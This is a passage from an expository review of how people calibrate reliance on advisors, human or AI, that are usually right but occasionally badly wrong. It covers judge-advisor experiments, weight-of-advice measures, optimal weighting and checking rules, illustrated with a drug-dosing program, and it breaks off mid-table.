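# How people calibrate trust in advisors who are usually right but occasionally badly wrong

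## Advice, reliance and calibration

Calibrating trust in an advisor means relying on it as much as the quality of its advice warrants. For example, a program that recommends drug doses to a hospital pharmacist might be right in 98 cases out of 100. In the other two, it recommends ten times the correct dose, enough to kill the patient. All 100 recommendations look alike on the screen, and the pharmacist has to decide whether to follow each one.

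People who ignored the program would lose a lot of good advice, but if they always obeyed it, they would eventually poison someone. Human advisors can pose the same problem, such as a financial adviser with years of sound tips and one ruinous one, or a senior doctor who very occasionally misses something obvious. Psychologists have studied advice mainly with human advisors, engineers have studied how operators supervise automated machinery, and computer scientists have more recently begun to study advice from AI. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines advice broadly, as any opinion or information that one person shares with another who faces a specific decision. Researchers now commonly count a machine's recommendation as advice too.

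### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a single experimental design, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). Treffenstädt explains in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017) that research on group decisions had dealt mostly with groups of equal partners, while research on individual decisions had left other people out. The new design covered cases where one person recommends and another decides and answers for the result, as when a patient consults a doctor or a manager hears from a consultant. Sniezek and Buckley called the person who decides the judge and the source of the recommendation the advisor.

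In the usual experiment, the judge answers a series of questions. For each one, the judge first answers without help, then sees the advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer, which may be the first one again, the advisor's, or something in between. Some experimenters, but not all, then reveal the correct answer so that the judge can see whether the advice was good. This is called outcome feedback.

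*General method*, a chapter of a University of Oxford thesis, describes two such tasks. In one, participants guess when a twentieth-century event took place by dragging a marker onto a timeline. A picture of the advisor then moves to the date it suggests, and participants can adjust their marker. On trials with feedback, a gold star marks the correct year. In the other task, two boxes of dots flash up for 300 milliseconds. Participants say which held more, see the advisor's opinion, and answer again. The software keeps adjusting the difficulty so that first answers are right about 71% of the time. A computer generates all the advice in both tasks, so the experimenter can control how often the advisor is wrong.

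When the answers are numbers, researchers can express how far the advice moved the judge:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first dates an event to 1930, the advisor suggests 1950, and the judge settles on 1936. The judge has moved 6 of the 20 years toward the advice, so the weight of advice is 6/20, or 0.3. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. One limitation is that the measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate.

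It also needs answers that fall on a scale. *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) separates judgment tasks, which ask for a quantity, from choice tasks, which ask the judge to pick an option. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports that Sniezek and Buckley used choice tasks. For these tasks, researchers often count how many times the judge abandons a first answer for the advisor's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counting how often the final answer matches the advice would not measure reliance, because a judge who already held that answer has not relied on anyone. The design therefore depends on having the judge's first, unaided answer.

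About 82% of the 143 studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed used laboratory experiments. In a typical one, students or other laypeople receive the opinions of anonymous strangers, decide within minutes, and stand to gain or lose a small payment. An advisor can be wildly wrong about a date, but the error cannot hurt anybody, so these simple experiments provide much better evidence about large errors than about harmful ones.

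### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards an advisor, and reliance is acting on its advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and they measure reliance by watching what the judge does.

Trust and reliance often go together. *Trust is a two way street* cites a 2001 experiment by Sniezek and Lyn Van Swol in which judges' trust in their advisors predicted how readily they took the advice. But a person can distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A pharmacist alone on a night shift, with no time to work out each dose, may have to use a dosing program she distrusts. A colleague on the day shift may think highly of the program and still check every recommendation against the patient's chart.

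Questionnaires can also mislead when people express high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, whether or not it is right. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 experiments on reliance on AI, 20 of which collected ratings such as confidence or trust alongside behaviour, and concluded that the ratings do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the system when they should. When a program suggests a dose, the patient is affected by whether the pharmacist follows the suggestion, however much the pharmacist trusts the program.

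### How often and how badly

An advisor's error rate is how often it is wrong. Error severity is how much harm a wrong answer causes, or how far it deviates from the correct one. "98% accurate" describes only the error rate.

Suppose two programs recommend doses of a drug whose right dose is 50 milligrams. The first always recommends 59. The second recommends exactly 50 in 98 cases out of 100 and 500 in the other two. Both miss by 9 milligrams on average. The second has a far better error rate, 2% against 100%, but the first is much safer if the drug is harmless at 59 milligrams and deadly at 500. Moving only part of the way towards the advice does not remove the danger. A judge who starts at 50 and gives a recommendation of 500 a weight of 0.3 ends up at 185.

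The severity of a mistake also depends on what the judge would have done without the advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses ASHAs, community health workers in India, who can put medical questions to a chatbot. A health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and peers, so the chatbot has at worst failed to help. One who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This asymmetry depends on the health worker having a decent fallback. If a program correctly warns of a dangerous drug interaction that a pharmacist has missed, rejecting the warning can be fatal.

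### The two levels of calibration

A judge is well calibrated about the advisor as a whole if they rely on it no more and no less than its record deserves. A judge who does this may still be bad at telling which particular recommendations to follow.

Suppose that the pharmacist works out a dose for each of the 100 patients before looking at the program's. In 90 cases the two agree, and both are right. In the other ten they differ. The program is right in eight of those, and the pharmacist is right in two, the two overdoses. Alone, the program would get 98 doses right and the pharmacist 92. Only the ten disagreements leave anything to decide, and here is how four pharmacists might deal with them:

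| Pharmacist | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right doses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 96 |
| Carla | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Dev | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 92 |

Over-reliance is accepting advice that should be rejected, and under-reliance is rejecting advice that should be accepted. Carla, who accepts everything, over-relies twice, and Dev, who accepts nothing, under-relies eight times.

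The program is right in eight of the ten cases where it and Ben disagree, and Ben follows it in eight. But he rejects two good recommendations and accepts both overdoses, so he gets fewer doses right than if he had accepted everything. He would still look perfectly calibrated to anyone who checked only how often he accepts its advice.

The scores in the last column count every wrong dose equally. If the pharmacists' own mistakes are off by only a milligram or two, Dev, who has the worst score, has hurt nobody. Ben and Carla have each sent two patients a tenfold overdose.

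Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the two levels into mathematics. They define a judge's reliance level, γ, as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the judge's own:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ judge's own)

γ is 0.8 for Ana and Ben, 1 for Carla and 0 for Dev. Guo and colleagues compare real judges with an ideal judge, who has the same information and draws every correct conclusion from it. Reliance loss is what a judge loses by having a higher or lower γ than the ideal judge, and discrimination loss is what a judge loses by accepting the wrong recommendations at a given γ.

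If the patients' charts contain enough information to expose both overdoses, the ideal judge behaves like Ana and gets 100 doses right. An ideal judge held to Ben's γ of 0.8 would also get 100, so Ben has no reliance loss, and his four wrong doses are all discrimination loss. Carla accepts every recommendation, and nobody who does that can get more than 98 right, so her two wrong doses are all reliance loss. Guo and colleagues divide such losses by the most that human and machine together could gain over the better of the two alone. Here that is two doses, so Ben's discrimination loss is 2 and Carla's reliance loss is 1. Because the framework uses payoffs, a researcher can also penalize an overdose far more heavily than a one-milligram error.

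If the charts gave no sign of the overdoses, even an ideal judge could not imitate Ana. The judge would have to choose between Carla's policy and Dev's, and the better choice would depend on how bad an overdose is compared with the pharmacist's own errors. How much weight an advisor deserves therefore depends partly on the judge's alternatives.

### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Researchers usually say that advice should have been rejected if it turned out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this definition leads to contradictions, as it does in Ben's case. He does worse than the program would have done alone, which suggests that he relied on it too little. Yet half of his mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as relying too much. Guo and colleagues find the same puzzle in published experiments, where people with AI help do better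 than people alone but worse than the AI alone, yet lose the most by accepting bad advice. They reserve "over-reliance" for a judge whose γ is higher than the ideal judge's. Their objection is especially strong for an advisor that rarely fails. If an advisor has been right 98 times in 100, it is sensible to accept its next answer unless something about the case speaks against it, even if that answer turns out to be wrong.

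Researchers also disagree about whether to count the judge's first answer when measuring reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, ten compared only the advice and the final answer. Another ten also used the first answer, and so considered only cases in which either the judge or the advice, but not both, was right at the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the possible outcomes in those cases. A judge who starts right and gets wrong advice can hold firm (correct self-reliance) or give way (over-reliance). A judge who starts wrong and gets right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or refuse to (incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance). If a pharmacist makes the same mistake as the program and sticks to it, the case counts as over-reliance under the first method but is excluded from the second.

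A judge who is rarely misled may have a good advisor rather than good judgment about when to trust it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI, and it misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they had initially been right. But if an advisor is wrong only 2% of the time and its errors fall evenly, even a judge who accepts all its advice will be misled in only about 2% of such cases. Measuring how careful the judge is requires looking only at cases in which the advice was wrong. When two AI systems in the same study agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

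*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system. The system combined an assessment of the car's photographs with one of its specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. The system was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Participants who could see the assessments agree still followed the advice more often, and they became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Seeing the assessments conflict did not change participants' behaviour.

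Experimenters can observe plenty of errors when an advisor is wrong one time in four. A participant who saw 20 recommendations from the pharmacist's program would see only 0.4 errors on average.

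## How much weight such an advisor deserves

Researchers need a standard for judging whether people rely on an advisor too much or too little. When the answers are numbers and the aim is accuracy, a short formula gives how much weight a judge should give the advice. That weight can be low even for an advisor that is nearly always right, because a few terrible answers can outweigh many good ones.

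### The best fixed weight

Suppose that a judge and an advisor estimate the same quantity. Neither leans high or low, and their errors are independent, so knowing one person's error gives no clue to the other's. The judge gives the advice the same weight, w, every time:

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice

For estimates that lean neither way, the average squared error is the variance. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the size of a typical error. If the judge's errors have variance V_J and the advisor's have variance V_A, the variance of the final estimate is

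(1 − w)² × V_J + w² × V_A

Raising w removes some of the judge's error and lets in more of the advisor's. The total is lowest where the two effects cancel, at −2(1 − w)V_J + 2wV_A = 0, which gives

w = V_J / (V_J + V_A)

In an example from *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015), the judge's variance is three times the advisor's, so the advice deserves a weight of 3/4. Equal variances give a weight of 1/2. Many experimenters use 1/2 as their benchmark, but *Context of advice* points out that it is correct only if the advice is exactly as reliable as the judge's own estimate. The formula never gives 0 or 1 as long as both parties make some errors, so even a poor advisor deserves a little weight.

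With ordinary advisors, the exact weight matters little. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to date historical events and showed them other students' answers as advice. In hindsight, the best weight to give the advice averaged 0.44, but the students used 0.27. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut their remaining error by only about 3% for the better-informed half and 5% for the rest.

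### What rare failures do to it

Misjudging how much weight to give an advisor does more harm when the advisor has rare, severe failures. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and an advisor's have a standard deviation of 2, the best weight for the advice is 100/(100 + 4), or about 0.96, so the judge should adopt the advice almost entirely.

Now suppose the advisor is that good in only 98% of cases, and in the other 2% its errors have a standard deviation of 100. Its variance becomes

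0.98 × 2² + 0.02 × 100² = 3.92 + 200 = 203.92

Nearly all of that comes from the failures. The best fixed weight drops to 100/(100 + 203.92), or 0.33, which reduces the judge's typical error from 10 to about 8.2. Any fixed weight above 0.66 is worse than ignoring the advisor, and a judge who sticks with 0.96 has a typical error of 13.7.

This result depends heavily on squaring the errors, which makes an error of 100 count 2,500 times as much as an error of 2, instead of 50 times as much. The advisor's average absolute error is about 3 and the judge's is about 8, and the fixed weight on the advisor that minimizes this measure is roughly 0.92. The right measure depends on how quickly harm grows with the size of the error. With drug doses, one huge error can do far more harm than many small ones, so squared error fits the pharmacist's problem better than absolute error.

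In *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery simulated evolution to test the effect of rare bad advice. Each agent gave advice a fixed weight, which its offspring inherited, and agents with more accurate final answers reproduced more. Without bad advice, the best weight was 0.5. When advisors occasionally gave extreme answers, the population evolved to give advice less weight, although most agents never received an extreme answer themselves. Jaquiery reports that a rate of 0.6–0.9% was enough to lower the weight to 0.2–0.3. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives about 0.47 for errors of the size and frequency described, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

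### Weighting, averaging and choosing

A judge has to know both variances to use the formula, and people seldom do. Soll and Larrick (2009) compared two strategies that require less information, averaging the two estimates and choosing whichever seems better. They concluded that judges should usually average, and choose only when one party is clearly better and the judge can tell which.

A good reason to average two estimates is that when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, their average must be closer to it than they are on average, as *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* explains. But the improvement can be small. If the right dose is 50 milligrams, the pharmacist proposes 45 and the program proposes 500, the average is 272.5. That dose is off by 222.5 milligrams, while the two proposals are off by an average of 227.5, and it could still kill the patient.

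Bednarik and Schultze added weighting to the comparison and asked what happens when the judge misjudges the difference in ability. They write m for the advisor's variance divided by the judge's. A judge who gets this ratio wrong acts as if it were p × m, so a p above 1 means that the judge overrates themselves, and a p below 1 that they overrate the advisor. Each strategy then leaves a certain share of the judge's original error variance:

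| Strategy | Share of the judge's error variance that remains |
|---|---|
| Averaging | (1 + m) / 4 |
| Weighting | m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)² |
| Choosing | m if pm is below 1 (the judge takes the advice), otherwise 1 |

Suppose the judge's typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, so that m is 0.44. Averaging leaves 36% of the judge's error variance, and choosing the advisor leaves 44%. Weighting leaves 31% if the judge knows m, and no more than 33% if the judge's estimate of m is 50% too high or too low. Averaging works best when the two are about equally good or the judge is badly mistaken about the difference. Choosing beats weighting only when one is far better and the judge knows which one but greatly underestimates the difference.

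Judges can also combine the simpler strategies by averaging the two estimates unless one party's variance seems at least three times the other's, and in that case choosing the estimate from the party with the lower variance. Bednarik and Schultze found that weighting still does better in a wide range of situations, because picking the wrong expert can lead to large errors.

Their model assumes that errors follow a bell curve, on which very large errors almost never happen. That makes an advisor with rare failures easy to misjudge. Someone who has seen only its good answers would put its variance at 4 when it is really 204. In the example above, a judge who makes this mistake ends up with 1.89 times the original variance by weighting accordingly, 2.04 times by choosing the advisor, and 0.76 times by averaging. Averaging takes no account of ability, so it is the safest of the three for a judge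 who may have badly overrated the advisor.

### The gap between the two estimates

All of these strategies set the weight before the judge sees the advice. If errors follow a bell curve, this loses nothing, because the weighted average is the best possible use of the two numbers. When an advisor occasionally fails badly, using a fixed weight wastes useful information, because a failure usually puts the advice far from the judge's own estimate.

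In the example, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of √(100 + 4), or 10.2, when the advice is sound. When it is a failure, the figure is √(100 + 10,000), or 100.5. A gap of 40 is therefore very unusual for sound advice and quite ordinary for a failure. To find the chance of a failure, the judge multiplies how common each kind of advice is by how readily it produces the observed gap:

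P(failure | gap) = 0.02 × F / (0.02 × F + 0.98 × S)

F and S are the heights at that gap of the bell curves for failures and for sound advice. At a gap of 40, F is 0.0037 and S is 0.000018, which makes the chance of a failure about 81%. At a gap of 10, the chance is 0.3%, below the 2% that applied before the judge saw the advice.

The best weight follows directly. Advice known to be sound would deserve 0.96, and advice known to be a failure would deserve 0.01. The judge averages these two weights according to the chance of each:

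| Gap | Chance of a failure | Best weight | Distance the judge should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.95 | 19.0 |
| 30 | 13% | 0.84 | 25.1 |
| 40 | 81% | 0.19 | 7.7 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.01 | 0.7 |

The judge should follow the advice most of the way if it differs from their own estimate by up to about 30, but should hardly move once the gap is a little larger. This policy reduces the typical error to about 2.8, compared with 8.2 for the best fixed weight and 10 without advice. Experiments disagree on whether people treat distant advice this way.

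Perception researchers use the same reasoning to explain how people locate a speaker by sight and sound. According to *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, the best strategy is to work out one answer assuming that sight and sound share a source and another assuming that they don't, then weight each answer by the probability that its assumption is true. The brain should merge signals that are close together because they probably share a source, which is unlikely for signals that are far apart. Fixed weights work here too when the discrepancy is small, but *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* notes that they offer no principled way to handle inconsistent signals.

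Once the gap reaches about 36, the advice is more likely than not to be a failure. The gap test misses about 28% of failures, mostly milder ones, because their gaps are smaller than that by luck. It seldom casts doubt on sound advice, which exceeds a gap of 36 only about once in 2,400 times.

When the advice is 40 away from the judge's estimate, moving 7.7 toward the advice is the best the judge can do with only those two numbers. The truth is probably near the judge's estimate, but it may well be near the advice instead, so a judge who can redo the calculation or ask someone else should do that.

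### When to check

Much advice offers no number to move towards. A program approves a prescription or flags it, and the pharmacist can accept the recommendation or spend time checking it. Checking pays when

chance of a failure × loss it would cause × chance that the check catches it > cost of checking

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which AI systems draft financial briefs. A full check takes 27 minutes and catches every error, while a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix. Checking therefore saves time if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error.

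For the program that fails in 2% of cases, a check that catches 90% of the failures is worthwhile if an overdose is at least 56 times as bad as doing one check. It clearly is when the overdose may be fatal and the check takes a minute or two. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms, the cost of checking can limit the use of an AI tool more than the frequency of its errors does. If checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it, the tool saves little time.

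The loss in the rule should be what a successful check would save. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) subtracts the cost of redoing the work and allows for the chance that the person redoing it also gets it wrong. Checks can also reject good advice, and *Human versus automation in responding to failures* includes these false alarms in a similar expected-value calculation. False alarms matter a great deal when failures are rare. If the program recommends 2 overdoses in 100 cases, a check that catches 90% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of sound recommendations will stop an average of 1.8 overdoses and reject 4.9 correct doses.

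It also makes sense to use the chance of a failure in the case at hand rather than the advisor's overall rate. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the program was wrong in 2% of all cases but in 20% of the cases where it and the pharmacist disagreed. Disagreement over yes-or-no advice signals a higher chance of error, as does a large gap between the two estimates when the advice is a number.

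*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) applies the rule to each increase in thoroughness. A more thorough check is worthwhile if the benefit of catching more errors outweighs the extra resources it uses. Lijo treats checking as a search in which each additional minute is less likely to reveal an error. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average, and takes 10 minutes to repair if found and 600 if missed. The judge should then check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong, about 4 minutes if 2% are, and not at all if fewer than 0.85% are.

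A judge who follows this rule lets errors through at a constant rate of 0.85% as long as the advisor's error rate is above that. A better advisor saves the judge time but doesn't make the results safer until it is good enough to use unchecked. The rate stays exactly constant because of Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors, and it would vary if a finite check could catch every error.

### Shared errors, unknown rates and weak judges

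The formula and the gap test both assume that the judge and the advisor make independent errors. If someone has typed a patient's weight incorrectly and both the pharmacist and the program use it, they may agree on the wrong dose. The pharmacist then sees no gap and becomes more confident. Advice that depends on the judge's own estimate is less useful even without a shared mistake. In one of Yaniv's experiments, a computer generated the advice by adding years to the judge's estimate or subtracting them from it. This advice reduced the average error only from 65.6 years to 63.4, whereas independent advice from other students had reduced it from 56.2 to 44.8.

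A check can also share the fault it is meant to detect. Anand and Singh model an automatic test that takes few resources but becomes unreliable when the tools it depends on degrade, alongside independent checks that take more resources but don't have this weakness. Once the judge is suspicious enough of the tools, the best policy is to switch from the automatic test to an independent check. If no independent check is likely to save enough to justify the resources it takes, the best policy is to stop checking. Their results come from mathematics and simulation, without data from systems in use.

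The calculations also require a failure rate, which is hard to estimate when the judge has seldom or never seen the advisor fail. A wrong guess affects the gap test less than it affects the fixed weight. If the judge in the numerical example thinks failures occur in 0.2% of cases when the true rate is 2%, the judge will calculate a best fixed weight of 0.81 instead of 0.33. But at a gap of 50, the judge will still put the chance of a failure at 97%. The mistake matters at intermediate gaps, such as 40, where it lowers the estimated chance from 81% to 29%.

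A judge who follows the checking rule can lose a lot of time by underestimating the failure rate. Lijo gave an AI reviewer drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew the true rate, no wrong figures got through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. This saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors. In Lijo's theoretical model, overrating an advisor's reliability tenfold wastes up to 33.5 minutes per task, compared with only 7 for underrating it tenfold. A judge who is unsure of the failure rate should therefore err towards overestimating it.

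Finally, a judge has to be fairly good at the task to notice that advice is strange. If the judge in the numerical example had a standard deviation of 50 instead of 10, a gap of 40 would mean a 1.2% chance of a failure rather than 81%. The gap would have to reach about 170 before a failure was more likely than not, and only about one failure in eight would produce a gap that large. The best fixed weight on the advice would be 0.92, so someone who knows little should follow nearly all the advice, including most of the advice that is badly wrong.

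The checking rule treats weak judges the same way. If a person is unlikely to recognise an error even after looking for it, checking may not be worth the effort. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can separate workers who check the AI's output from workers who accept it unchecked. Both groups are acting reasonably given the effort checking takes and what they gain from it, but an employer or a patient may have much more to lose from the errors they let through.

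## How people weigh a single piece of advice

A pharmacist using a dosing program for the first time does not know its track record. She has her own estimate of the dose, the program's recommendation, and whatever the supplier has told her about the program. People in this position usually move their estimate part of the way towards the advice, but less than its accuracy warrants.

### How far people move

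Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 independent groups of participants, 17,296 people in all. On average, people moved 39% of the way from their first estimate to the advice. How far they went depended on what the experimenters had told them about the advisor:

| What the description suggested | Average weight of advice | After correction for missing studies |
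|---|---|---|
| Low quality (such as a novice) | 32% | 29% |
| Neutral (such as another participant) | 37% | 36% |
| High quality (such as an expert) | 48% | 41% |

The last column corrects for the possibility that studies that found low weights were less likely to be published. The correction lowers the experts' figure the most, although the evidence of missing studies was clear only for all the results together, not within any of the three groups.

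When Bailey and colleagues tested several factors together, only how the advisor was described predicted the overall weight people gave the advice. Participants' age, their gender and how individualistic their country was made no detectable difference. The accuracy of the advice might have mattered too, but they could establish it for only 35% of the results and left it out of the combined analysis. When people first encounter an advisor, they can hardly respond to its accuracy except through what they have heard about it. If a supplier truthfully calls a program "98% accurate", people will probably give its advice as much weight as an expert's, even if the other 2% of its answers are deadly.

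Low and neutral descriptions of an advisor led people to give the advice similar weight. Bailey and colleagues found a small difference between the two in their regression but treat them as equal in their discussion. They suggest that people treat an average advisor much like a poor one because they weigh the risk of bad advice more heavily than the chance of good advice.

How far people move toward advice also depends on the type of question. When the description was neutral, they moved 35% of the way on questions with one correct answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on more subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts and ratings. A question about a drug dose is more like the first type than the second.

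The usual benchmark of 50% is for an advisor who is as accurate as the judge. If an expert has a third of the judge's error variance, the judge should move 75% of the way towards the expert's advice. The experts' 48% would then be 27 percentage points too low, a larger shortfall than the 13 points for someone who moves 37% towards an equal.

People tend to favour their own estimate and give advice less weight than its accuracy deserves, which researchers call egocentric discounting. *Context of advice* describes the effect as robust and not caused by a general inability to combine estimates.

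*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy people lose by giving advice too little weight. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged its direction, then saw an artificial adviser's judgment and confidence. In the first experiment, the advisers were on average as accurate as the participants, so the ideal weight for their advice was 0.5, but participants gave it 0.36. The loss was greatest with the best adviser, which was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, and ideal use of the same information would have added another 12. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, so they knew far more about their advisers than a pharmacist knows about a program on her first day using it.

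### Why people favour their own estimates

One explanation is that people know why they gave their own answer but seldom know why the advisor gave a different one. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, build on this idea and assume that people can reduce the imbalance by collecting more advice. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* distinguishes a rational version of the explanation, in which people rely on the reasons that led them to their answer, from a biased version, in which they look for reasons to support an answer they have already given.

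Soll and Mannes tested the rational version in a 2011 experiment, described in Jaquiery's *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*. Participants made estimates and later saw them again next to an advisor's. On some questions, the experimenters secretly swapped the labels, so that the advisor's number appeared as the participant's own. If people were relying on their original reasons, they should have found their real estimates more convincing under either label. Instead, they gave more weight to the number labelled as their own. They also discounted advice at least as much when they could no longer see the cues behind their first estimate. Both results count against the rational version but are consistent with the biased one, because people can find reasons for any number they believe is theirs.

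People might also discount advice because they think they are better at the task than the advisor. Participants in a study by Zonca and colleagues estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisor's at 56%, when the true figures were 46% and 45%. They overrated the advisor about as much as themselves, which gave them no reason to favour either. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants both accuracies before each block of trials, but participants still used good advice too little. With the best advisor, they fell 10 points short of what they could have achieved. Overconfidence therefore cannot fully explain discounting, though it may well add to it when people don't have such figures.

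The third candidate is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* gives two reasons to doubt it. People still discount advice that arrives before they have seen the question, when they have no first answer to start from. Their adjustments also cluster at three points (no movement, a middling amount, and all the way to the advice), but if anchoring were the cause, we would expect most people to stop a little short. The article also notes that people discount advice about novel situations, where they have hardly more evidence for their own view than for the advisor's. This is another problem for the explanation based on reasons. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* points out that anchoring and unequal access to reasons could both contribute.

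Jaquiery proposes that people trust their own opinion by default, because it is theirs. Other people can be careless or hostile, so evolution or culture may have favoured caution towards them. The proposal fits the swapped-label result and the finding that accurate information about both parties does not remove the bias. But it is hard to test, and Jaquiery calls it speculation.

A default of this kind would sometimes be useful. In the earlier numerical example, the fixed weight that minimised squared error was only 0.33 for an advisor that failed hugely in 2% of cases. People's usual weights are not far above that, but they give much the same weight to advisors that never fail badly, so the match is a coincidence.

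### Ignoring, compromising and adopting

An average weight of 39% does not mean that a typical person moves 39% of the way toward the advice. If 25 out of 100 people ignore the advice, 15 adopt it completely, and 60 move 40% of the way, the average is 39%, even though 40 of the 100 have not combined the advice with their own estimate at all.

Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice experiments and found that the weight people gave to advice peaked at 0 (ignoring it) and 1 (adopting it fully), with a third peak in between. He therefore models the process in two steps, called hurdles. People first decide, with little effort, whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise take the second step, which requires more effort, and decide how far to move towards the advice.

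*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis that Helmer, Ventura and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, applies this model to more than 100,000 decisions from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common choice overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But studies and individuals differed a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

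The two steps matter when an advisor can be badly wrong. Suppose 100 pharmacists each correctly think a patient needs 50 milligrams, and the program recommends 500. If they all move 39% of the way toward the recommendation, every patient gets about 225 milligrams. If 39 pharmacists adopt the recommendation and 61 ignore it, the average dose is the same, but 39 patients get 500 milligrams and the rest get the right dose. If doses above 200 milligrams are lethal, all 100 patients die in the first case and 39 die in the second. If only doses above 300 milligrams are lethal, nobody dies in the first case, but 39 still die in the second.

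Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the average weight alone. They also cannot tell whether a warning made more people reject the advice or made everyone accept a little less of it.

### Advice far from the judge's own view

When an advisor is rarely but severely wrong, an ideal judge would follow advice fairly close to their own estimate and largely disregard advice very far from it. People do give distant advice less weight, but their behavior resembles this ideal only to a limited extent.

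In experiments published in 2004, Yaniv classified advice about historical dates as near, intermediate or far from each participant's own estimate. Participants gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. Yaniv and Milyavsky later found that people with several advisors gave answers that looked as if they had dropped the opinions furthest from their own and averaged the rest.

Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, suspected that using three broad categories had obscured part of the pattern. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated flight distances between European capitals. The students believed their advisor had come 7th out of 100 in an earlier test, but the advice came from a computer that raised or lowered each student's own estimate by 5% to 75%.

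Students gave little weight to the advice closest to their own estimates. The weight rose steeply as the distance grew, then fell slowly. When the advice was closest, they left their estimates unchanged about 80% of the time, apparently because they saw no difference worth acting on. They still became more confident, so a weight of 0 does not always mean that the advice had no effect. Schultze and colleagues found the same curve in five more experiments, including one on the calories in food and one on historical dates that closely followed Yaniv's method. In the later experiments, people still ignored 30% to 40% of advice that was moderately far from their estimates.

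The falling weight gives only limited protection, because as the distance grew, people moved a smaller share of the way but a larger amount. The ideal judge's movement shrinks to almost nothing once the gap is large enough. Schultze and colleagues found no such drop, even when the advice differed from the judge's estimate by 150%. Their participants kept moving further, and the increase at most slowed down.

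But those participants had no reason to expect advice that was occasionally badly wrong. A tenfold overdose is 900% above the correct dose, far outside the range of these experiments, and a pharmacist might reject it.

Discounting distant advice can also lead judges to ignore the corrections they need most. When advice is far from the judge's estimate, someone is badly wrong, and it may be the judge. The Schultze experiments cannot show how often discounting helps or hurts, because the computer calculated the advice from the judge's own estimate, not from the right answer.

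### Advisors who might mislead

Jaquiery ran two experiments of this kind. Participants dated events on a timeline, as in the earlier task, and rated each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive before giving a final answer. They were told that one advisor would give the best advice it could, and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". In fact, the computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way, scattering them around the correct year with a standard deviation of 11 years. Participants did not learn the correct answers during the main trials, so they could judge the advisors only by their descriptions and the advice itself.

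After exclusions, the first experiment had 17 participants and repeated an earlier study that had produced the same results. The second had 46 participants and used a new advisor on every trial, drawn from either a helpful group or a group in which some might mislead. Participants gave the advice these average weights:

| | One advisor of each kind | New advisor each time |
|---|---|---|
| Rated deceptive | 0.18 | 0.06 |
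| Rated possibly deceptive | 0.32 | 0.29 |
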